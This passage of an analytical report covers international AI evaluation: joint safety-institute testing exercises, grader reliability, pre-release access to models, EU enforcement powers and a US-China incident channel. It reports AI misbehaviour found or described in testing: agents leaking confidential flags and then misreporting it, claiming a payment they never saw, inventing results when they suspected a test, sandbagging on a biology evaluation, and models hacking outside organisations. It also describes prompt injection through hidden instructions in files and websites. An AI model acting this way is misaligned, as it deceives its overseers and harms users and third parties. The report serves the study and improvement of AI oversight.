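Dropping government approval removes only part of the delay, because researchers still have to collect data. Bengio said at the launch that studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two. Speed can reduce quality too, since the Panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Bengio and colleagues also warn that governments that act too soon may entrench measures that do not work.

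One compromise would be for governments to approve a short yearly statement of agreed facts while the experts remained free to publish everything else. Negotiators could then hold one another to those facts without delaying urgent warnings. But if approval required consensus, a single reluctant government could block a sentence on loss of control, and the fate of the summits' language on catastrophic risk suggests that this would happen. For now, the independence of the two AI assessments is probably worth more than the acceptance that approval would bring. Even the IPCC's approved summaries have not ended disputes over what to do about climate change.

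### Where an assessment stops

Experts writing an assessment can use only the evidence they can get, and neither AI body has the power to test an unreleased model or make a developer disclose its results. Bengio pointed out at the launch that companies use internal versions of their models that outsiders cannot see. The UN Panel reports that even government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. An assessment can draw attention to missing evidence, but others, such as the national institutes that test models directly, have to obtain it.

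Both bodies also refrain from recommending policy. When an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the UN Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, Bengio replied that making recommendations was not its role. Ressa argued that this restraint makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. The members come close to a recommendation when they call a UN platform for dialogue with developers "one promising option", but they do not propose a binding limit on capabilities or say when a developer should have to stop.

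The UN Panel's mandate also excludes military AI. Its members can describe how a model finds flaws in widely used software, but they cannot assess how an army might use that ability. The mandate therefore leaves out one of the main reasons a government might resist limits on its own developers.

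## Running a joint evaluation across countries

The national AI safety institutes use the Network to try to make their tests of models comparable, so that a result from one country means the same thing in another. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The United States hosted the founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024.

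### The change of name

In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes set out to align its members' AI safety research, testing and guidance. In December 2025 the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain became the coordinator. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*, the new name reflects the members' priority of keeping measurement science up to date with the technology.

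This explanation fits the members' joint exercises, which had been about test methods from the start. It is also easier for ten governments to agree on how to calculate a margin of error than on which dangers matter most.

The change can also be read as a retreat from safety. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names. At the launch, a fact sheet from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American institute's parent agency, described the aim as "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation". By February 2026, NIST described American aims quite differently. Its *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American institute takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence",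 and that it will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests".

Both readings may be right. A focus on measurement lets a government that dislikes the language of safety keep working with governments that still use it. But members can share a method for measuring a dangerous ability without agreeing that anyone should act on the result.

### How a joint test works

The largest exercise so far, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

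1. The institutes choose a question, some models and a set of tasks. In one half of the exercise they asked how safely agents behave when a task involves fraud or sensitive information, and whether other models can grade them. They adapted most of the tasks from public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and Kenya wrote ten new ones.
2. They translate the tasks. Native speakers checked translations into eight languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. They also had to translate parts of the simulated software tools that the agents used, and a name changed in a task but not in the matching tool could make the tool fail.
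3. They fix the settings. These include the prompt (the instructions the model receives), the tools it can use, and its temperature, which controls how random its answers are. In the cybersecurity half, each agent had ten attempts at each task. It could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, on each attempt.
4. They run the tests. Singapore ran the fraud and information tests in all nine languages, while Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office shared the cybersecurity tests.
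5. They grade the results. In the fraud and information tests, two models judged each agent's actions, and so did people who knew the language.
6. They compare scores and read the transcripts, to find out whether a difference comes from the model, the translation, the settings or the grader.
7. They publish the methods and results. The institutes released these to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), but without naming the models.

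Even a good translation can change what a task tests. In an earlier exercise, a request to "forge" handwriting was translated into Malay as a request to "copy" it, which sounds much less suspicious. Differences in national law can have the same effect. Some prompts asked for help in copying protected works, but the Canadian team found that one of those works, T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was already out of copyright in Canada.

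### The exercises so far

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint exercises. The Network (2024) published an account of the first, a pilot in November 2024. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the multilingual half of the February 2025 exercise. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) covers the other half, on cybersecurity. Singapore and South Korea later ran a test of their own, reported in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026).

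| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a multilingual test in 14 languages | 95–96% in mathematics, 73–83% in reading |
| February 2025, safeguards | Singapore, with repeat runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to defeat safeguards | 85% and 74% of answers acceptable |
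| February 2025, cybersecurity | United Kingdom | Mistral Large | 40 hacking challenges in English and Korean, and a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts | None in the summary |
| July 2025, leakage and fraud | Singapore | One large closed model and one smaller open-weight model | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | 46% and 23% of tasks passed |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | United Kingdom, Australia, EU | Two open-weight models | 119 hacking challenges from two benchmarks | About 8–11% on the harder set, 57–68% on the easier |
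| June 2026, data leakage | Singapore, South Korea | Two closed models and one open-weight model | 12 routine office, customer service and personal tasks | 15–58% of runs fully correct and safe |

American participation declined over the three Network exercises. The United States helped lead the pilot and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis in February 2025, but it was not among the nine participants in July 2025. The July teams still used American code for one of the hacking benchmarks, and the American institute hosted the Network's meeting in San Diego that December.

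No joint exercise is known to have tested an unreleased frontier model or to have changed a release. Every model the members named was already available to download, and they warned in the February 2025 summary that the results did not indicate whether any system was appropriate for release. The British and American institutes did test an Anthropic model before its release in 2024, but they did so outside these exercises, with "separate but complementary" tests, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024).

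There is no evidence that frontier developers would have acted differently without the joint exercises. The exercises were meant to improve the institutes' methods. The models they tested are now so far behind the frontier that their scores matter little, but the problems the institutes ran into would arise with any model.

### How much the setup changes a score

The pilot used public tests that were probably too easy to tell leading models apart. The institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn how to run a test together, not to produce new results about the model. In the mathematics test, Singapore's score was 89.9 percent, more than five points below the American one. The institutes shared their code, read one another's transcripts, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's final answer and in their limits on the length of its reasoning. After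 corrections, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

The gap in reading-test scores came from a legitimate choice about how to prompt the model. Britain gave the model basic instructions and no worked examples, and it scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, which raised the score to 82.7. The British approach might be closer to casual use, while the American one better shows what the model can do with expert help.

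This affects any rule that depends on a test score. If governments had set a capability threshold at 80 on this test, the same model would have crossed it in Washington but not in London. Governments that share a threshold therefore also need to agree on a test procedure, including how hard evaluators must try to get the model's best performance.

For the July 2025 cybersecurity tests, the institutes agreed on a baseline and then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference, and none mattered nearly as much as the choice of benchmark. Neither of two alternative prompts had a significant effect. When testers removed one of an agent's programming tools, the agent usually found a simple way round it, such as running the missing type of command from inside the other tool.

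Temperature was the exception. On the easier benchmark, raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 led one agent, Model E, to try more than twice as many distinct actions but lowered its average score by 39 percent. The other agent, Model F, was less sensitive, possibly because its other settings kept its answers from becoming too random. The report's conclusions wrongly attribute the decline to Model F, and UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the mistake, so anyone relying on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

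Doubling the token limit to 5 million also produced almost no extra successes, although Model E reached its limit in about 81 percent of its failures on the harder benchmark. The extra tokens made little difference because the agent tended to repeat plans that had already failed. Model F more often gave up early. Seah and colleagues caution that a more capable model might make good use of the extra tokens, so a limit that was more than enough in 2025 could make a newer model look weaker than it is.

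Testers' mistakes caused some of the agents' failures. In one challenge, the instructions referred to a file called encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for error messages found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 percent of Model E's failures and 40 percent of Model F's. The tasks were still solvable, but the scores may understate what the agents could do, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overstating it.

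### What the agent tests found

An agent can do harm in more ways than a chatbot because it can take actions as well as answer questions. The July 2025 tests on fraud and leakage covered three situations. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or website contained hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to someone else. The rest were ordinary requests with a trap, such as a list of posts to publish, one of which contained a password.

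The larger model passed between 33 and 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 percent. The models in the February 2025 chat test gave acceptable answers 85 and 74 percent of the time. The exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with safeguards designed for conversation working less well once a model can act.

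An agent could fail these tests without behaving unsafely, because refusing an ordinary task or being unable to operate the tools also counted as a failure. In English, agents failed about 30 percent of the ordinary tasks at the execution stage. The Canadian team noticed the opposite problem in Farsi, where one model seemed better at resisting hidden instructions than it was in English. The team suspected that the model was just worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected the models to become less safe in that language as they became more capable.

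The June 2026 exercise dealt with this by scoring correctness and safety separately. The tests did not involve anyone attacking the agent. In one task, the agent had to arrange a meeting with an outside company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes included a reminder, meant only for colleagues, to consider suing that company. An agent that never sent a summary could not leak the reminder, so the graders ignored any safety criterion that the agent had no chance to break, and reported how often this happened.

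Agents met most of the individual criteria but often failed to meet all of them in the same run. Across the two sites, they satisfied between 74 and 94 percent of the correctness criteria and between 80 and 100 percent of the safety criteria, yet at most 58 percent of runs were fully correct and fully safe. In a customer service task with a pushy customer, two of the three agents did everything the task required in all ten of their runs at Singapore's site but broke at least one safety rule each time, which a test of task completion alone would have missed.

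Reading the transcripts showed problems that a final answer can hide. One agent recognised that it must not tell a customer about internal risk flags, told the customer anyway, and then recorded that it had not. Another said it could see a flight payment confirmation, though none had appeared, and added the flights to the user's calendar. In a few cases an agent remarked that it seemed to be in a test and invented results instead of completing the task. Such behaviour makes a test less informative about real use, and more realistic tools only partly solve the problem.

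### Where human and automated graders disagree

Large evaluations depend on automated grading because models can grade thousands of answers more cheaply than people can. The exercises are useful evidence of how far to trust automated grades.

In the February 2025 chat tests, the automated grader and the human grader disagreed on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. The rate was between 5 and 10 percent for Farsi, French and Korean, and lower for the other four languages. The most common cause was an answer that gave harmful information after a warning, because the automated grader often treated the warning as enough to make the answer acceptable.

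An overall disagreement rate can make an automated grader look better than it is. The Japanese team published full counts for 800 answers from one of the datasets, 400 from each model. Human graders found 111 of them unacceptable, and the automated grader missed 59 of these, more than half. It never rejected an answer that a person had accepted, so it still agreed with the human graders about 93 percent of the time. The human graders could see its verdicts, which may have raised the agreement rate.

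In the July 2025 exercise, the organisers kept the automated verdicts out of the main grading sheets. Disagreement was higher, averaging about 23 percent for one grading model and 28 percent for the other, and ranging from 15 to 41 percent across languages. Agents' actions are harder to judge than a single answer. Both grading models were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than people. Both classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless, and they tended to pass an agent that had started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question.

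Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. Annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some chose "not applicable" where others forced a pass or a fail. Narrower questions help reduce such disagreement. In June 2026 the graders had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as whether any email disclosed an access key, instead of a general question about sensitive information. People then reviewed a tenth of the transcripts.

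### When a gap between two sites is real

Suppose two institutes each test the same model on 200 tasks. The model passes 124 (62 percent) at one site and 136 (68 percent) at the other. The institutes should check whether chance could explain the gap before they look for a fault in the setup. The standard error of the difference is roughly how much the gap would vary if they repeated the comparison with new samples of similar tasks.

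standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points

The observed gap of 6 points is about 1.3 standard errors. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to 15 points, so the results are compatible with both no difference and a large one.

A bigger test would settle the matter. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 6-point gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, each site needs

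tasks per site = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.68 × 0.32) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 990

That is about five times as many tasks, and correspondingly more translation and grading.

The institutes can do better without extra tasks if both use the same 200 and share the result for each one. Suppose the model passes 120 tasks at both sites, 4 only at the first and 16 only at the second. The scores are still 62 and 68 percent, but the sites disagree on just 20 tasks, and 16 of those favor the second site. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 80 times. The gap is therefore probably real, and the teams can look for its cause in those 20 tasks.

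Few of the comparisons in these exercises had samples large enough to detect small gaps. In the July 2025 exercise, the larger agent attempted 156 tasks in each language and passed 57.1 percent in English and 47.4 percent in Farsi. Treating the two sets as separate samples gives this 9.7-point difference a standard error of 5.6 points, so even a gap this wide could be due to chance. Seah and colleagues sensibly put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact scores.

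Repeated attempts at a task reduce uncertainty about how an agent handles that task, but they do not replace testing it on new tasks. In the cybersecurity tests, an agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about half of the tasks in the easier benchmark, so a single attempt would have been misleading. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The June 2026 results illustrate both points. Singapore and South Korea gave the same agents the same tasks, but each built its own test environment. On the six tasks that Singapore had designed, one agent was fully correct and safe in 35 of 60 runs (58.3 percent) at Singapore's site and 21 of 60 (35.0 percent) at South Korea's. The gap is about 2.6 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, but it was the largest of six such gaps, and the other five were all below 5 percentage points. Nearly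 all of it came from whether the agent completed the task correctly, as the sites recorded 60 and 59 fully safe runs. The environments differed in several ways, including how the agent put questions to a simulated user, so the comparison does not identify the cause. With only six tasks, it is also weak evidence about how the sites would compare on others.

None of these calculations accounts for grading errors. If an automated grader misses half of the unsafe answers at both sites, the two scores may agree closely but both be far too high.

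### What the members agree on

The Network has begun to turn this experience into common guidance. In February 2026, after the San Diego meeting, it published eight points of consensus, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and fit the model's settings to the purpose of the test. They should check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, state the uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

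Most scientists would regard these as ordinary good practice, and no government had to give anything up to accept them. But the exercises had not always followed them. Singapore's scores in the pilot included no margin of error, and the published results for each language in 2025 came from a single run.

Members left harder questions open. They did not agree on whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm, or how flexible a standard report should be. They also did not settle what evaluators should do first when money is short, how to test a whole system rather than only the model inside it, or how much to reveal about a dangerous capability. Three institutes have since published papers on some of these questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Canadian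 institute, for example, favours openness about methods but would withhold details that could help someone misuse a model.

The Network completed a longer document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations other than the developer that test models, and many of its recommendations address problems from the joint exercises. It advises evaluators to check automated graders against human graders on a representative sample, calculate how many tasks they need, keep full logs and begin with a small trial run. It also advises them to look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online, and to report any sign that a model has detected it is being tested.

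The document also recommends tuning prompts on one part of a benchmark and reporting the score on another, since a prompt tuned on the final questions would inflate the result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final score. On a 200-task benchmark, that leaves only 40 to 60 tasks for scoring. In the example above, the standard error of the difference between the two institutes would rise to between 9 and 11 points. The document notes that the proportions can change with the size of the benchmark, but institutes that want to compare results precisely will need much larger sets of tasks or a smaller share for tuning.

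The guidance covers only existing automated tests, most of which measure ability. It excludes attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. It also mostly leaves out agents, which the members plan to take up next. These omitted areas are central to the severe risks that ministers described at Seoul in 2024, and the 2025 exercises had tested both safeguards and agents. The omissions give some support to the view that the agenda narrowed when the name changed. However, the document says later publications may cover these areas, and simple automated tests are a reasonable place for new evaluators to start.

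Common methods could still gain some legal force. The EU's code of practice requires signatories' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and agreed guidance would give officials something to compare a developer's tests with. But the Network's document also excludes the interpretation of results, so two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score, and still have no common basis for deciding whether the model is too dangerous to release.

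## Getting access to models before release

The institutes in the Network need access to a frontier model to test it before release, and this normally requires the developer's permission. The European Union now also has a law that can compel developers to give access to their models in some circumstances. Either way, the value of a test depends on what the developer provides.

### What each level of access reveals

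A developer can let evaluators use the same interface as its customers, or it can give them much more.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | What an ordinary user could get from the model, and how easily its safeguards fail | Abilities that the safeguards block |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Abilities that the test prompts fail to bring out, or that the model holds back |
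| Visible reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers | Whether the model suspects a test or gives a wrong answer on purpose | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples | What an attacker could get by retraining the model | Weaknesses in the product built around the model |
| The weights | How the model works internally, through tests the developer cannot watch | How the developer trained it and what its own tests found |
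| Internal documents | Earlier test results, incidents and staff disagreements about them | Anything that staff did not test or write down |
| Models used only inside the company | Abilities that have not reached the public, and how far staff rely on them | Abilities of models still in training |

Deeper access carries more risk for the developer. The model's weights are among its most valuable property, and giving a government a copy creates another that a spy could steal. Evaluators can avoid this risk by working on the developer's computers, but the developer may then be able to see which tests they run.

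Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions on growing a dangerous virus. Through the public interface, a new model refuses most of the questions and answers 5 correctly. A version without safeguards answers 48 correctly. The model's written reasoning shows that it worked out several of the other answers, noted that the questions looked like a safety test, and then gave wrong answers. After the evaluators fine-tune it on harmless laboratory problems, it answers 71 correctly. Evaluators who could neither read the reasoning nor fine-tune the model would have reported that it was below the threshold.

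The numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic. In 2024 researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit, and the University of Cambridge trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. Someone who stole a model's weights could fine-tune it too, so the higher score is the relevant one for judging the harm a theft could cause. Evaluators also need the finished product, because they cannot test safeguards on a version that lacks them.

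### The joint tests of late 2024

The American institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 (MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*). It then worked with the British institute to test two models before their release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that October, and OpenAI's o1, released that December.

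The institutes gave both models tasks in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and compared the scores with those of models already on the market. They also tried to defeat Claude's safeguards. Each institute used its own tests. For hacking, the US institute used 40 public challenges, while the UK institute used 47, most of which it had written privately.

In the American hacking test, Claude solved 32.5 percent of the challenges and the best comparison model solved 35 percent, a difference of one challenge. In the British test, Claude solved 36 percent of the apprentice-level problems and the best comparison model solved 29 percent. o1 solved 45 percent of the challenges in the American test, including three cryptography challenges that no comparison model could solve. Both institutes found they could routinely get round the version of Claude's safeguards they tested.

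The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so they adapted their software to it. They published the results for Claude four weeks after its release. There is no public evidence that either test changed a release, although the developers got an outside view of their models while they could still act on it.

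### Access by consent in 2026

In May 2026 the American institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow classified testing, and evaluators from across the government can take part.

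NIST's announcement does not specify a minimum testing period, who may publish results, or whether foreign governments may see them. In 2024 the American institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart when giving feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI. By May 2026 the centre had renegotiated its agreements with both companies to match the Trump administration's priorities.

A presidential order of 2 June 2026 created a second route for models with advanced hacking abilities. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and the director of the National Security Agency decides with the help of a classified benchmark. If it does, the developer can give federal testers up to 30 days with the model before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft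 allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The scheme is voluntary, and the government cannot block a release even if its testers have not finished.

CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that officials completed the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information and received 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the disclosure revealed the framework "very partly".

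The American centre has also become less open. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). This makes it harder for other governments to learn from its tests or judge how independent they are.

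Britain's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and also has access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It publishes some of its findings, including those on GPT-6.2 Astra, but its tests have no known minimum length. The European Commission has also relied on consent. On 1 June 2026 it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, a model launched in April that had worried officials in Washington and Brussels (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

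All the developers in these arrangements are American-owned. No Chinese developer is known to give any of these governments early access.

### How Britain lost access for 17 days

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies".

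Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers, and said it was working with the American government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the testers.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) called the change a softer stance on international safety work. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

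The American request had a reasonable security rationale. A model that can find flaws in widely used software is dangerous to share before someone has repaired the most important ones. But British systems run much of the same software, and the British institute has experience that could help find those flaws. The testers lost access after only a request from the White House, which shows how much power a home state has without passing a law. Constantin (2026) had reported in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, that the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

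### Access by law in the European Union

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, under the EU's AI Act. Its AI Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to show whether a provider complies, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the provider to give access to the model through an interface or to its source code.

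The Commission can then order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing to give access to a model.

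The Commission has much stronger powers than the British institute, but they mostly apply to models already on the European market, so they do not guarantee access before release. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe, as some have done with individual products, although the model could still harm Europeans.

The first test of these powers concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. It sent them requests for information on matters including security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog summary of Euronews reporting.

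Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. However, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

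Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its provider puts it on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so the companies have a strong argument that this exemption applies.

There are two main replies. The first is that the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and this duty makes little sense if it begins only on the day of release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The second is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents hacked real organisations. This argument looks weaker, because the phrase refers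 to planned trials outside a laboratory and fits an accidental escape badly.

The Commission would have an easier case if a model involved in an incident were already on sale in Europe. If the companies win the dispute over the exemption, European officials may have no power over a model when outside testing could prevent the most harm.

### What a tester risks by being strict

A tester that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending that developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute cannot compel a company to share a model without new legislation. A developer that disliked a report could offer less time with the next model or withhold the version without safeguards. There is no public case of a developer shutting out a government tester over harsh findings, and Britain lost access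 in September because of a decision in Washington.

The testers know this, and might soften a conclusion or leave a result unpublished unasked. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a mild report could mean either a safe model or a cautious tester.

The pressure is greater when a developer can choose among several testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select. This overlooks the government tests but accurately describes much of the private market.

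The problem may soon affect the six American companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). They agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor could uncover a lot from inside a company, but will find it harder to be strict if the company can hire a different one.

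There is still a good case for relying on cooperation. A willing developer can build special versions of a model, explain how its safeguards work and fix faults before release, whereas one under legal compulsion may have its lawyers answer each question as narrowly as possible. Government testers also gain expertise by working regularly with the people who build the models, and they learn about new abilities months before a regulator could open a case.

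Some evidence supports this argument. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The centre found the flaws after release, but early access had helped it understand the system. This case passes the counterfactual test because OpenAI acted differently as a result of what the testers told it. In contrast, the European Commission was still assessing in December companies' replies about incidents from the summer.

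These successes mostly involve faults that a developer is glad to learn about, because fixing them improves its product. They are weak evidence of what would happen if testers concluded that a profitable model should not be released at all. A legal right of access would help in that situation, since the developer could not retaliate by withholding its next model from the testers. This right could coexist with voluntary cooperation. Bank supervisors can legally inspect a bank's records but still learn a lot from informal conversations with its staff.

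An American law would do far more than a British one. It would also need to protect the testers from their own government, given the reports about the centre's ties to the White House.

### Models that developers keep for themselves

Most early-access arrangements are designed for models that a developer is about to release. But a company can use its strongest model internally for months to write code, run experiments and help train the next one. During that time the public cannot see what the model can do, and a fault in it could affect its successors.

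The risk also extends beyond the company. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) lists disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had hacked third parties during testing. Taylor established the American centre and now runs an AI company. A check scheduled for the last few weeks before release could have come too late to prevent those incidents.

Existing law covers this stage poorly. Besides the research exemption, the preamble to the EU's AI Act indicates that the Act's duties for model providers should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes. Those processes must not be essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A model that only helps staff do research might be exempt, however capable it is.

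California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and to send summaries of those assessments to the state, normally every three months. The state learns what a company has concluded about its own models, but state officials do not get to test them.

The American centre's evaluations of unreleased models show that outside testing at this stage is practical. Deciding when it should begin is harder, because there is no fixed date to work from, as there is with a release. A model inside a company changes continually, and its use may spread from a few researchers to thousands of automated agents without any announcement. One option is to require an outside test before a developer lets a model work with little supervision or gives it access to the internet, and to repeat the test at fixed intervals during training and internal use.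 Evaluators would need a lasting presence at the company, which would have to trust them with its most closely guarded work.

Access to models before release becomes more important when a company pauses releases. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to hold back advanced models gave it more time to improve their safety. But if a company keeps using and improving its models during a pause, the gap between its internal models and those outsiders can examine will grow.

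## Warning another government of an incident: the United States and China

An AI model can do damage in another country before any outside tester has seen it, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 showed. The developer's home government must then decide whether and how to tell the affected country. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel through which one government would alert the other to a serious event involving an AI model. They have published very little about how it would work.

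### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their accounts of the meeting. The agreement was a political commitment that covered only this decision and included no means of verification.

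Donald Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). They did agree to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), and Trump invited Xi to Washington for the autumn.

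On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and proposed an alert system in which each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent described it as a channel for communication, not a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on chips, a constant source of friction, out of the talks. They had also reportedly planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, but the final agreement did not include this. The Chinese officials did not respond publicly to the alert proposal that day.

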